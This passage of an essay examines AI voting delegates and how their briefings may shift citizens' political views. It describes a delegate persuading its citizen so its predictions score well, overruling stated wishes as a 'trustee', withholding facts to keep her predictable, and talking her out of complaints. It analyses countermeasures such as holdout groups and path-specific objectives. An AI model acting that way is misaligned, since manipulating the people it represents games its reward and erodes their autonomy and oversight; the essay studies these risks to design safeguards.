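This works only if the uninformed citizens really are uninformed. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking a second oracle the same question, because the first would then be predicting a world that the second had influenced. Marta could unintentionally do something similar if she asked a chatbot about parking fees when her delegate stayed silent. Earlier briefings and conversations with neighbours would also bring back some of the delegate's influence.

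The method also works better for predictions than for briefings. A briefing is useful only if someone reads it, so a developer can't judge its usefulness from people who never saw it. If the developer instead trains the delegate to write briefings that citizens approve of, the delegate again has an incentive to persuade them.

Another objection is that the counterfactual answer is the wrong one to give. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, argues that it describes a world in which nobody has read the answer, so it no longer applies once somebody does. People consult an oracle to be influenced by what they learn, and Heitzig is more worried about an oracle that can choose between several self-fulfilling answers. Heitzig proposes reporting a range. In simple cases it runs from the baseline to the value that repeated forecasting would settle on, which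 is 60% to 70% in the road-charge example. Publishing this range would be honest, but a delegate still couldn't decide how to vote if the range were 45% to 55%.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) hides the answers only in the simulated world that the system uses for planning, so no real person has to be left uninformed. But a delegate built this way would need an accurate model of how uninformed citizens respond, and the best way to build one is to leave some real citizens uninformed and record their responses.

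### Ignoring one path of influence

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a method that still scores the system on people it has influenced, but excludes influence through "delicate" parts of the world from the score. A part is delicate if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to do harm by manipulating it, and the paper gives a person's political beliefs as a possible example. The developer picks a default action, estimates what state the delicate part would have been in after that action, and scores every other action as if the delicate part were in that state.

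A delegate's message can improve its score in two ways:

message → Marta's view → delegate's score

message → time Marta saves → delegate's score

Suppose Marta would oppose road charges if she read the default material, a plain official summary. Her delegate predicts that she will support them and sends her a persuasive briefing, which wins her over and saves her three minutes of reading. Ordinary training rewards the delegate for both the correct prediction and the saved time. A path-specific objective compares the prediction with the answer she would have given after reading the summary, so the delegate gets credit only for the saved time.

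This gives the delegate no reason to keep Marta from changing her views, unlike the penalties for shifting preferences that Carroll and colleagues tested. If a conversation with her doctor changes her view, the delegate can represent the new one, but it can also do so when it caused the change itself by accident.

Farquhar and colleagues tried the method on Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. The method slowed the change in users' tastes with little loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to the training time. Tastes still drifted, because accurate recommendations changed people whether or not the system gained from it. They also drifted when the recommendations were random.

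The method therefore protects people only if they can withstand unintended influence. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable under such influence. That seems reasonable for party loyalties, but much less so for Marta's opinion of a bill she first heard about from her delegate.

The calculation is also difficult. Beyond a single step, the developer can't tell from experiments alone how much of an effect passed through Marta's view, so they need a simulation or extra assumptions. They also have to observe her beliefs, at least in part, and include every important path in the diagram. If it leaves out her neighbour, a delegate could still gain by persuading him to persuade her.

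### Dividing the work between institutions

A public authority could also separate the two channels by giving them to different organisations. One would interview citizens, hold their records and predict their votes. The other would write the briefings without seeing any individual's record or prediction, so it couldn't push Marta towards the vote the first organisation predicted. Neither would earn more when citizens agreed with a prediction.

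The separation would remove some useful personalisation. A briefing writer who doesn't know that Marta works nights can't tell her what road charges would mean for night workers, although she could choose that topic herself from a list. The interviewer could still influence her through its questions. If both organisations use the same language model, or models with similar defaults, their mistakes may be biased in the same direction.

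A single briefing office would itself have considerable power, so citizens should be able to choose between briefings from several sources, including the bill's supporters and opponents. People may pick the source they already agree with, so the operator could assign the first briefing at random and let citizens choose any others. Random assignment would also let the operator measure how much the sources differ in their effects.

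Outsiders need to be able to check all this. Erikson proposes independent audits of chatbots' voting advice, run by a politically independent agency where one exists. Elsewhere, universities or civil society groups could run them, with funding and data access from governments or the companies. Few voters would read the results, but journalists would report them. The most useful data for auditing delegates would be the predictions recorded before each briefing and the lists of who did and didn't receive one, because an auditor could use them to repeat the holdout comparison.

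### What EU law covers

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one. One reason, given in the European Commission's *Recital 62*, is the risk of undue outside interference with the right to vote. The Act exempts systems whose output people don't see directly, such as tools for organising a campaign. The duties for high-risk systems of this kind were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

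The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give more detail, and the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. *Intentionality Unlocked*, European Partnership for Democracy's analysis of the draft, reports that the draft covers applications that match voters with parties or candidates, whoever runs them. The draft leaves out general recommendation systems that happen to affect political opinions, and chatbots that refuse to give voting advice.

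A delegate that recommends a candidate therefore seems clearly covered, and one that recommends a vote in a referendum probably is too. Hidalgo's system may not be, because it predicts votes on bills before parliament, which are neither elections nor referendums. Someone might argue that the exemption for unseen output applies to a delegate that votes in a referendum without showing its citizen anything, though such a delegate would have little in common with a campaign-planning tool.

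The larger gap is that the rule depends on a system's intended purpose. Under the draft guidelines, a system isn't high-risk just because it could incidentally influence an election. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) makes the same point about AI features on online platforms, which can sway opinion even if that isn't their stated purpose. A delegate's maker could say that the delegate only predicts what citizens want, even if a holdout test showed that its predictions moved them by 4 points. Regulators could close part of this gap by treating a measured effect as grounds for classifying a system as high-risk.

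### What separation costs citizens

The simplest way to stop a delegate influencing Marta is to stop it telling her anything, but then she can't correct it. If it doesn't tell her that it expects her to vote yes because she once praised cycle lanes, she can't explain that she praised them as a driver who wanted bicycles out of the way. She could find out that something was wrong only by checking how it voted.

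After each vote, the delegate could explain its reasoning to the citizen it represents and mark her later answers on related subjects as influenced by the explanation. It could still use those answers to represent her, while the operator measured its accuracy on citizens who hadn't seen an explanation. This leaves less data for measuring accuracy, but it seems better than keeping the reasoning secret.

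If briefings are useful, holdout groups also leave citizens less prepared for some votes. If each briefing skips a random 5% of citizens and there are 200 bills a year, the average citizen misses ten briefings a year. The operator can avoid most of this harm by interviewing the holdout group early in the week, briefing them straight afterwards and holding the vote at the weekend. But it would then measure only the effect of the first few days.

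Measuring the effect of years of briefings would require some people to go without them for years. In a city of a million, a group of 2,000 would be only 0.2% of citizens, and they could still get their information elsewhere. A small platform has too few users to do this. If Habermolt had split the 91 users in Low and colleagues' count into two groups, the measured difference between the groups would have been uncertain by about 20 percentage points in either direction. Even in a large city, the people in the group without briefings would have to agree to it, and those willing to do so for years may be the ones who needed the briefings least.

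## When changing a citizen's view is legitimate

Evidence that a delegate influenced a citizen's view does not show that the delegate did anything wrong. Suppose Marta's support for road charges is 40 out of 100 in January and 55 after a year of briefings from her delegate. The delegate voted against the charges in the spring but now votes for them. If a holdout group of similar citizens stayed at 40, the briefings probably caused the change, but a good newspaper might have had the same effect.

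Holdout groups and training on uninformed citizens both use the baseline view as the correct answer. Many democratic theorists would object, because they don't think a person's initial view deserves special protection.

### Influence as a normal part of democracy

In the tradition of the philosopher Jürgen Habermas and the political scientist James Fishkin, political discussion is supposed to change people's minds. Weinberg (2026) explains in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that, on this view, a collective decision is legitimate to the extent that it comes from free, equal and reasoned exchange among people willing to revise their opinions. Fishkin and Mansbridge (2017), in their *Introduction* to deliberative democracy, consider whether it could make the public will more authentic. If it can, Marta's 55 might be more truly her own view than the 40 she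 held before she knew much about the subject.

This defence covers only some kinds of influence. Weinberg says participants need relevant information, must be able to speak and be heard on roughly equal terms, and should aim at the common good rather than tactical advantage. A year of briefings could provide the information. Equal terms are harder to provide, because the delegate's maker reaches a million people while Marta can answer only her own delegate. She also never has to justify her view to a night-shift worker who would pay the charge. Weinberg warns that if the delegate adapts each briefing to its reader, people in the same debate can end up working from different facts.

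Elected politicians also influence the people they represent. In *Rethinking Representation*, the political theorist Jane Mansbridge (2003) distinguishes the traditional "promissory" representation, in which candidates make promises and voters check whether they kept them, from "anticipatory" representation, in which politicians do what they expect voters to approve of at the next election. In the anticipatory form, the preferences that matter are those voters will hold at that election. These may differ from their current ones, and politicians have years to influence them. A mayor might introduce road charges in her first year against most voters' wishes, then spend three years explaining why.

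A delegate trained on its citizen's approval is in a similar position, except that it seeks approval every month and no opponent campaigns against it. Mansbridge considers anticipatory representation legitimate, but thinks it should be judged by criteria other than promise-keeping. Her criteria mostly concern the quality of deliberation, and they apply to the political system rather than to one representative and one voter. By those criteria, nobody could judge Marta's delegate just by reading its messages to her.

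Lisa Disch, a political scientist and city councillor in Ann Arbor, objects to what she calls the bedrock norm, which is the view, held by nearly everyone, that representatives should respond to what their constituents want. Democracy Paradox's *Is Representation Democratic?* (2022) quotes her argument that the norm assumes people settle their preferences before they engage with politics. If representatives help to form those preferences, following the norm means responding to something they partly made. *Constituency Deliberation* (2015) calls this the constituency paradox.

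Representation can create groups as well as opinions. Nurses, bakers and cleaners who drive to work at four in the morning may not think they have a shared interest until a union or a politician starts speaking for "night workers". *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* (Fossen, 2019) traces the general idea back at least to Thomas Hobbes, who held that a people exists only because a sovereign represents it.

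Disch (2011), in *Toward a Mobilization Conception of Democratic Representation*, blames the difficulty on scholars' expectations rather than on voters. She would judge representation by its reflexivity, roughly how far the whole system brings out people's objections and responds to them. In a 2022 Democracy Paradox interview, *Lisa Disch on Representation, Constituencies, and Political Leadership*, she says that people want to control their representatives but also want creativity from them, including ideas they may not have imagined themselves. A delegate that only repeated Marta's own answers would give her control without creativity.

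### Why her new view may not settle the matter

Jon Elster's *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983 and reissued in 2016, asks why satisfying people's wants should be the test of a good social choice if something shaped those wants before the choice. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Keeping the grapes from him then seems to do him no harm, but he dislikes them only because he can't have them. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people adjust to their options in this way.

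If delegates passed the road charges and Marta came to like them because she was stuck with them, defending the vote by pointing to her approval would be circular. Her actual case is less clear, since both options were open and the briefings gave her reasons. Adapting isn't always a mistake, either. Bruckner, in *In defense of adaptive preferences*, argues that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing.

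*Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) offers a way to tell good influence from bad. Influence is covert if the explanation for a person's view would stop being the explanation if they knew about it. In one of Colburn's examples, a cinema flashes single frames advertising ice cream during a film. Viewers want ice cream and think this is because it tastes good. If someone told them about the frames, they might still want it, but they would need another reason to stand by that desire.

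Influence can go unnoticed without being covert. Marta learned from a briefing that traffic fell in cities with road charges. She may have forgotten which briefing it was, but the fact would persuade her just as much if someone reminded her.

Hanna Pitkin's account of representation adds that the people represented must be capable of judgment themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, Pitkin thought representatives should act in people's interests, and in a way those people don't object to. If a delegate had produced all of Marta's political views, her lack of objections would mean very little, because she would be judging the delegate by views it had given her.

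These theories differ on how much authority Marta's 40 has. On a view like Elster's, her move to 55 has to be justified. On a view like Disch's, so does the 40, because newspapers, parties and friends helped to produce it, and a delegate that kept her at 40 would be preserving their influence. Someone worried about adaptive preferences might want the delegate to say less, while someone who agreed with Disch would probably want more people arguing with it.

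Neither side could accept Marta's approval in December as proof that the delegate had represented her well, because Elster's argument makes that proof circular and Disch's standard concerns the whole system rather than one satisfied citizen. The two views are easier to combine than they seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Fossen's distinction between acting for someone and portraying them as something. A painter can portray a sitter as proud, but the sitter existed before the portrait. Similarly, a delegate that votes on Marta's behalf also portrays her as a person who puts clean air first. That may change how she sees herself, but she can still object that the portrayal is inaccurate.

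### Following stated views or judged interests

Political theorists call a representative who follows people's stated wishes a "delegate" and one who follows their own judgment of what is best a "trustee". Edmund Burke defended trustees in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgment to suit their opinion would be betraying them. An AI delegate could work either way, voting as Marta says she would or as it thinks would be best for her.

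The votes that Fulay and colleagues had models cast for 100 invented Americans in *From Delegates to Trustees* were a test of these two approaches. Besides the contested policies, the experiment included five questions where experts largely agree, such as vaccination and free trade. In the delegate version, the model simply predicted each person's vote. In the main trustee version, it scored how well off the person would be after a yes and after a no, from 0 to 100, in each of the next six five-year periods. The total for each option was

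U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + α³u₃ + α⁴u₄ + α⁵u₅

and the trustee voted for the option with the higher total. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 1, all thirty years count equally, and lower values give less weight to the future.

A trustee might score Marta's life at 50 in every period without road charges and, with them, at 30 in the first period, 45 in the second and 60 in each of the last four. The charges win 315 to 300 if α is 1, but lose 98 to 81 if α is 0.5. With α at 1, lowering every score for the charges by 3 points would also make them lose. Her vote therefore depends on α, which she may not have chosen, and on guesses about her life that nobody can check for decades.

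In the experiment, long-term trustees voted more in line with experts. Average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. On the contested policies, the trustees' drift towards the models' own liberal-leaning positions affected some groups much more than others:

| Invented voters | Match with the model's own position, delegate | Match with the model's own position, trustee |
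|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

The results on the expert questions don't necessarily show good judgment. Every model's own position already agreed with the experts on all five, so a trustee that just followed its defaults would have agreed with them too. The scores could also be unreliable. GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts on tariffs for 64% of the invented voters as a delegate but only 3% as a trustee, apparently because its answers depended on the wording. These models are old now, but more capable ones may not solve the problem, since the two larger models showed bigger gaps between delegate and trustee votes on contested policies than the two smaller ones.

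Correcting a trustee is difficult because Marta's objection doesn't prove the trustee wrong. It may predict that she will object today but approve in ten years. If it then explains its vote and moves her to 55, it can count the change as confirmation. A delegate that follows her stated views can't overrule her in this way, but it will follow views produced by its own briefings just as it follows any others.

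A reasonable compromise is to have the AI vote as Marta says and warn her when her vote seems likely to hurt her interests. The warnings could still influence her, but she would make the final decision. Fulay and colleagues say that an AI that defers less to people's stated views should tell them so.

Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, objects that the word "trustee" implies a hierarchy in which the representative knows better than the people represented. She prefers gyroscopic representation, in which voters choose someone who already shares their aims and then mostly leave that person alone. A citizen could similarly choose a ready-made AI with published principles, such as one that is cautious about taxes and supports clean air. It wouldn't need to learn anything from her, so there would be no learning process for its influence on her to distort.

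But Mansbridge thinks this works only if the representative has its own reasons to act as the voter wants and the voter has good information about those reasons. An AI's maker can change the AI's behavior with an update. Choosing between sets of principles would also bundle issues together, much as choosing between parties does.

### Losing practice at forming views

A delegate could also harm citizens without changing any of their opinions, if relying on it leaves them out of practice at forming their own. In AI Frontiers, Schneier and Sanders call this the most basic concern about AI proxies, citing Aristotle's idea that people develop themselves by taking part in democracy. They say we might accept forgetting how to drive once AI drives our cars, but probably not forgetting how to do democracy. If proxies argue among themselves and report only the result, citizens miss the discussions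 in which they would have worked out what they think.

Cosmos Institute's 2026 essay *Politics Cannot be Simulated* centers on the distinction between aggregating preferences and forming citizens, and gives augmented democracy as an example of aggregation. A few professional administrators could have governed ancient Athens much faster than an assembly that met about forty times a year and a council of 500 chosen by lot. According to the essay, the Athenians kept the slower system because its purpose was to produce citizens. Alexis de Tocqueville similarly defended juries because they taught people to take responsibility, although he thought they were slower than judges and more likely to make legal errors.

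The essay concludes that no AI system can provide this kind of education, because people get it only by sharing responsibility for real consequences with fellow citizens. AI can at most make it easier to take part, for example by rewriting a planning document in plain language for the residents it affects.

The Athenian example is less encouraging than the essay suggests. Only about 30,000 of the 250,000 to 300,000 residents had full political rights, and the essay mentions that the assembly executed its own generals after the battle of Arginusae. The essay offers no data showing that people who practise self-government make better decisions. The claim is still plausible, since people get better at most things they practise, but the size of the improvement matters a lot when the alternative is a delegate that saves everyone hundreds of hours.

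Schneier and Sanders also give the main reply, which is that most people already take no part in most decisions. Parents care about their children's education but rarely have time to read the assigned texts, and few people know which cases their local courthouse is hearing. They leave these matters to institutions. A delegate that votes on the details of a water-pipe bill would therefore take over from a legislator or an official, not from a citizen who had been considering the question.

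This reply seems right for most small bills, but it doesn't cover the few issues that people do discuss. If Marta used to argue with her sister about taxes and now lets her delegate deal with them, she has lost practice she used to get. That could also strengthen the delegate's influence, because she may become less sure of her views, and people in the Swedish choice blindness experiments were most likely to accept a false record of the answers they were least sure about. One option is to reserve some decisions for citizens, who could each receive two bills a year by lot and decide how to vote after discussing them with a small group of neighbours, without their delegates taking part.

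### Judging the move from 40 to 55

If consent is the standard, Marta's change of view is legitimate as long as she agreed to be influenced. Elster contrasts sour grapes with character planning, which is deliberately shaping one's own wants. If Marta asked her delegate in January for the best arguments against her own opinions, she was doing something like character planning. Ticking a box that says "briefings may affect your views" is much weaker consent, because it would permit a move to 95 as easily as a move to 55.

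The loop can corrupt Marta's consent when she renews it. By the time she signs up for another year in December, she has spent a year under the delegate's influence and may trust it enough to give it more freedom. The operator could make her consent better informed by telling her, for example, that last year's transport briefings moved readers 4 points towards yes. Even so, she can't consent on behalf of the drivers who will pay a charge that her changed vote helped to pass.

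Another standard is endorsement, under which a change is legitimate if Marta stands by her new view when she thinks it over. This permits almost any change she ends up glad about. Colburn discusses the philosopher Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman brought up to obey her husband. The woman doesn't want to wash the dishes, but on reflection she wishes she had no such disobedient desires. Her upbringing shaped the values she reflects with, so her endorsement can't justify that upbringing. Similarly, Marta might endorse her 55 because she is "someone who puts clean air first", a description that first came from the delegate. Developers face the same difficulty when they choose which of her preferences to reward in training.

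Colburn therefore requires independence as well as endorsement, and covert influence removes independence. An operator could test for such influence with an experiment. Suppose similar citizens who read the same briefings but never saw a predicted vote moved from 40 to only 52. About 12 of Marta's 15 points would then come from the briefings, whose arguments she can examine, and 3 from seeing her predicted vote. Disclosing this might not undo the 3 points, since warnings didn't reduce the effect of slanted writing assistants. The briefings' influence was arguably covert too if they persuaded her only because she didn't know they had left out the cost to night workers.

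A standard based on access to rival sources doesn't depend on how Marta feels. It permits the move to 55 if opponents of the charges had a fair chance to reach her, as they would in an election campaign. But people use delegates to save time, so the more useful hers is, the less she may read elsewhere. Its briefings could become her only source on the subject even if nobody blocked the others. Asking a different delegate may not help much if both run on models with similar defaults. The standard would protect her better if it required her to see the opponents' case, in their own words, before the delegate voted.

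The power to contest would let Marta challenge a briefing, an entry in her record or a vote, and get a response that could change it. Mansbridge distinguishes one-way accountability, in which officials explain their reasons, from two-way accountability, in which either side can start the conversation. A monthly report on the delegate's votes provides only the one-way kind. Weinberg recommends showing participants how an AI has categorised their input and letting them flag misrepresentations. If Marta had such powers, the move to 55 would be legitimate even if she never used them. But a persuaded citizen sees nothing to contest, so complaints may be rarest where the delegate's influence is strongest. If complaints go to the delegate, it could also talk the citizen out of them.

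Consent and endorsement rely on Marta's own answers, which the delegate may have shaped. Other people can check whether she saw rival sources and whether anyone could contest the briefings. For example, the drivers' association could challenge a briefing it thought was slanted, even if Marta liked it. A public system should probably rely mainly on these outside checks but also require her consent and endorsement. If the delegate met all four standards, it is hard to see what would be wrong with her new view, even though she wouldn't have reached it alone.

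Standards that apply only when a view changes would not cover a delegate that kept Marta at 40. The delegate might have found the traffic results from other cities and never mentioned them, because her existing opinion made her easy to predict. Since her opinion would have stayed the same all year, nobody would have had a reason to ask whether the delegate had influenced it.
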